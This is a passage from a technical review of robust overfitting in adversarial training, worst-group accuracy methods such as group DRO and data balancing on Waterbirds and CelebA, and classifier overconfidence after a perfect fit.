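For one residual network on CIFAR-10, early stopping based on 1,000 held-out images gave a robust error of 46.9%. Without early stopping, the final robust error was 53.0% with a tuned L1 penalty and 55.2% with a tuned L2 penalty. Wider networks had lower robust error but also overfitted.

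People labelled these images, so wrong labels could be part of the cause. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that adversarial training would produce label noise even from a clean dataset, because an attacked image keeps its original label even though the attack may have made the image more ambiguous. Ordinary training on a fixed set of strongly attacked CIFAR-10 images led to overfitting, but adding random noise to the images did not. Robust overfitting also faded when the attacks were small or when the training set contained only images that other networks classified easily.

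The lower limit on the noise in Dong and colleagues' theorem is proportional to the attack size multiplied by 1 − q, where q is the average probability that an unaltered image's label is right. If the labels are exact, q is 1 and the limit is zero, so the theorem does not guarantee any noise. An attack can still push an image across a true boundary, but Donhauser and colleagues' linear classifiers overfitted even when the attacks could not do that.

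More recent explanations rely less on noise. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, point to features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Under attack, wheels help the network distinguish a car from a frog, but they also raise the score for "truck". As training brings the loss close to zero, the network therefore stops relying on wheels, and its robust accuracy falls. Labels that give some probability to similar classes reduce the problem, and Wei and colleagues cite an earlier improvement from 41% to 48% on CIFAR-10.

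Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, attribute the fall in robust test accuracy during training to memorisation of difficult examples. On CIFAR-10, this accuracy began to fall when the network started to fit attacked versions of the 10,000 hardest training images. Removing hard images after 100 passes through the training data improved robust accuracy by more than it improved ordinary accuracy in ordinary training. The hardest images may include mislabelled ones, so these results do not separate the effect of label noise from that of difficulty.

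Robust overfitting was still unsolved in 2026. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as a central failure of adversarial training that early stopping and weight averaging only partly prevent. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that it also occurs with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns faster early in training, and recommends using robust accuracy on held-out data to decide when to stop. Testing deep networks on a task with computed labels, using attacks that provably leave those labels correct, would show how much robust overfitting remains without label noise.

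### Minority groups

Average accuracy can hide poor results on a small group of inputs. In Waterbirds, a dataset of photographed birds pasted onto new backgrounds, waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images (1.2%) show a waterbird on land. If the test images had the same proportions, a network could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose only 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy.

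Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group a network classifies least accurately. They compared ordinary training with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which concentrates on the group with the highest training loss. They tested both on Waterbirds and on CelebA, where networks had to recognise blond hair and few of the men were blond. The "standard" networks had a weak weight decay of 0.0001, and the "strong" setting raised it to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA.

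| Dataset and regularisation | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong weight decay | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
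| CelebA, strong weight decay | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

With group DRO, strong regularisation raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 45 points and changed average accuracy by at most 3 points. With ordinary training, it lowered worst-group accuracy. A regularised network can no longer fit every training example. Ordinary training leaves the errors in the rare group, where they add little to the average loss, whereas group DRO reduces the errors in that group. When a network fits every example, training loss is close to zero in all groups, so group DRO has little effect.

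Giving rare examples more weight in the loss has a similar limitation. With the logistic loss, multiplying an example's weight by 100 has about the same effect as lowering its margin by log 100, or 4.6. That matters when margins are around 5 but hardly at all when they are around 500. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) summarises theoretical work in which such weights did not change the linear classifier that training converged to. Early stopping or a strong penalty keeps the margins small enough for the weights to matter. This agrees with *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), in which strong L2 penalties reduced worst-group error in large reweighted networks but raised average error somewhat. The penalties did not help networks trained without reweighting.

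Balancing the data can achieve much of the same improvement. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared methods on four datasets. Worst-group accuracy averaged 73.5% with ordinary training, 78.4% with reweighted groups, 78.8% when examples were discarded until all groups were the same size, and 80.5% with group DRO. On Waterbirds, discarding examples left only 224 training images, and worst-group accuracy was 89.1%.

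All of these methods still used regularisation, because Idrissi and colleagues tuned the weight decay and stopping point of each one for worst-group accuracy on held-out data. Tuned this way, even ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, ordinary training's worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points across the four datasets.

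They also give an example in which the labels are essentially exact. One feature determines the class almost perfectly, a second, easier feature agrees with the class most of the time, and 1,200 others are random. With ordinary training, the model used the easy feature for most examples and memorised the exceptions through the random features. Discarding data solved this. Reweighting did too, but only with careful early stopping, because worst-group accuracy declined as training continued.

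Recent results are mixed. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) retrained only a network's output layer on held-out data, with no explicit regulariser in this step. The gains came mainly from the held-out data having better-balanced groups, and there was no gain when it was as imbalanced as the training set. Hill and colleagues also note that the Waterbirds dataset contains wrong labels, so it is imperfect evidence about exact labels.

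Balancing does not always work, however. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), reweighting did not raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, while group DRO raised it from 51.6% to 73.8%. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which trains a language model with a method related to group DRO, reports more even results across groups with a weight decay of 0.1 than with 0.01.

The best weight decay also depends on the method. *Rank2Replace* (2026) reports tests of invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that predict the label equally well in different settings. At one learning rate, raising the weight decay from 0 to 0.1 increased this method's worst-group accuracy from 51.1% to 60.5% and left its average accuracy at about 72%. The same change lowered both accuracies for two other methods at every learning rate. Balanced data therefore seem the better starting point.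 The case for strong regularisation is clearest when a method relies on weighting groups that the network could otherwise fit perfectly.

### Confidence after a perfect fit

When a classifier is trained on the logistic loss without a penalty, its confidence also rises after a perfect fit, because the margins keep growing, as described earlier. For an example with margin m, the reported probability of the right class is 1/(1 + e^(−m)). In a linear classifier, the smallest margins grow roughly as the logarithm of the training time. Training ten times as long therefore adds about 2.3 to them and makes the reported chance of error on those examples about ten times smaller, even if the classifier makes just as many mistakes on new inputs.

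Suppose a classifier gets 95% of new inputs right and is equally confident about all of them. If its outputs have size 2.9, its confidence is 95%, which matches its accuracy, and its average test loss is 0.20. If the outputs grow to 10, its confidence rises to 99.995% and the loss rises to 0.50, almost all of it from the 5% of inputs it gets wrong. Test loss can therefore rise without the classifier making more mistakes. This can happen even with exact labels, because a student with limited data still makes errors on new inputs.

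Weight decay and early stopping both limit the growth of the weights. Another remedy for overconfidence is to divide all the outputs by one constant, chosen to make the predicted probabilities as accurate as possible on held-out examples. This corrects the overall level of confidence without changing any decision, so overconfidence alone is a weak reason to give up a perfect fit.
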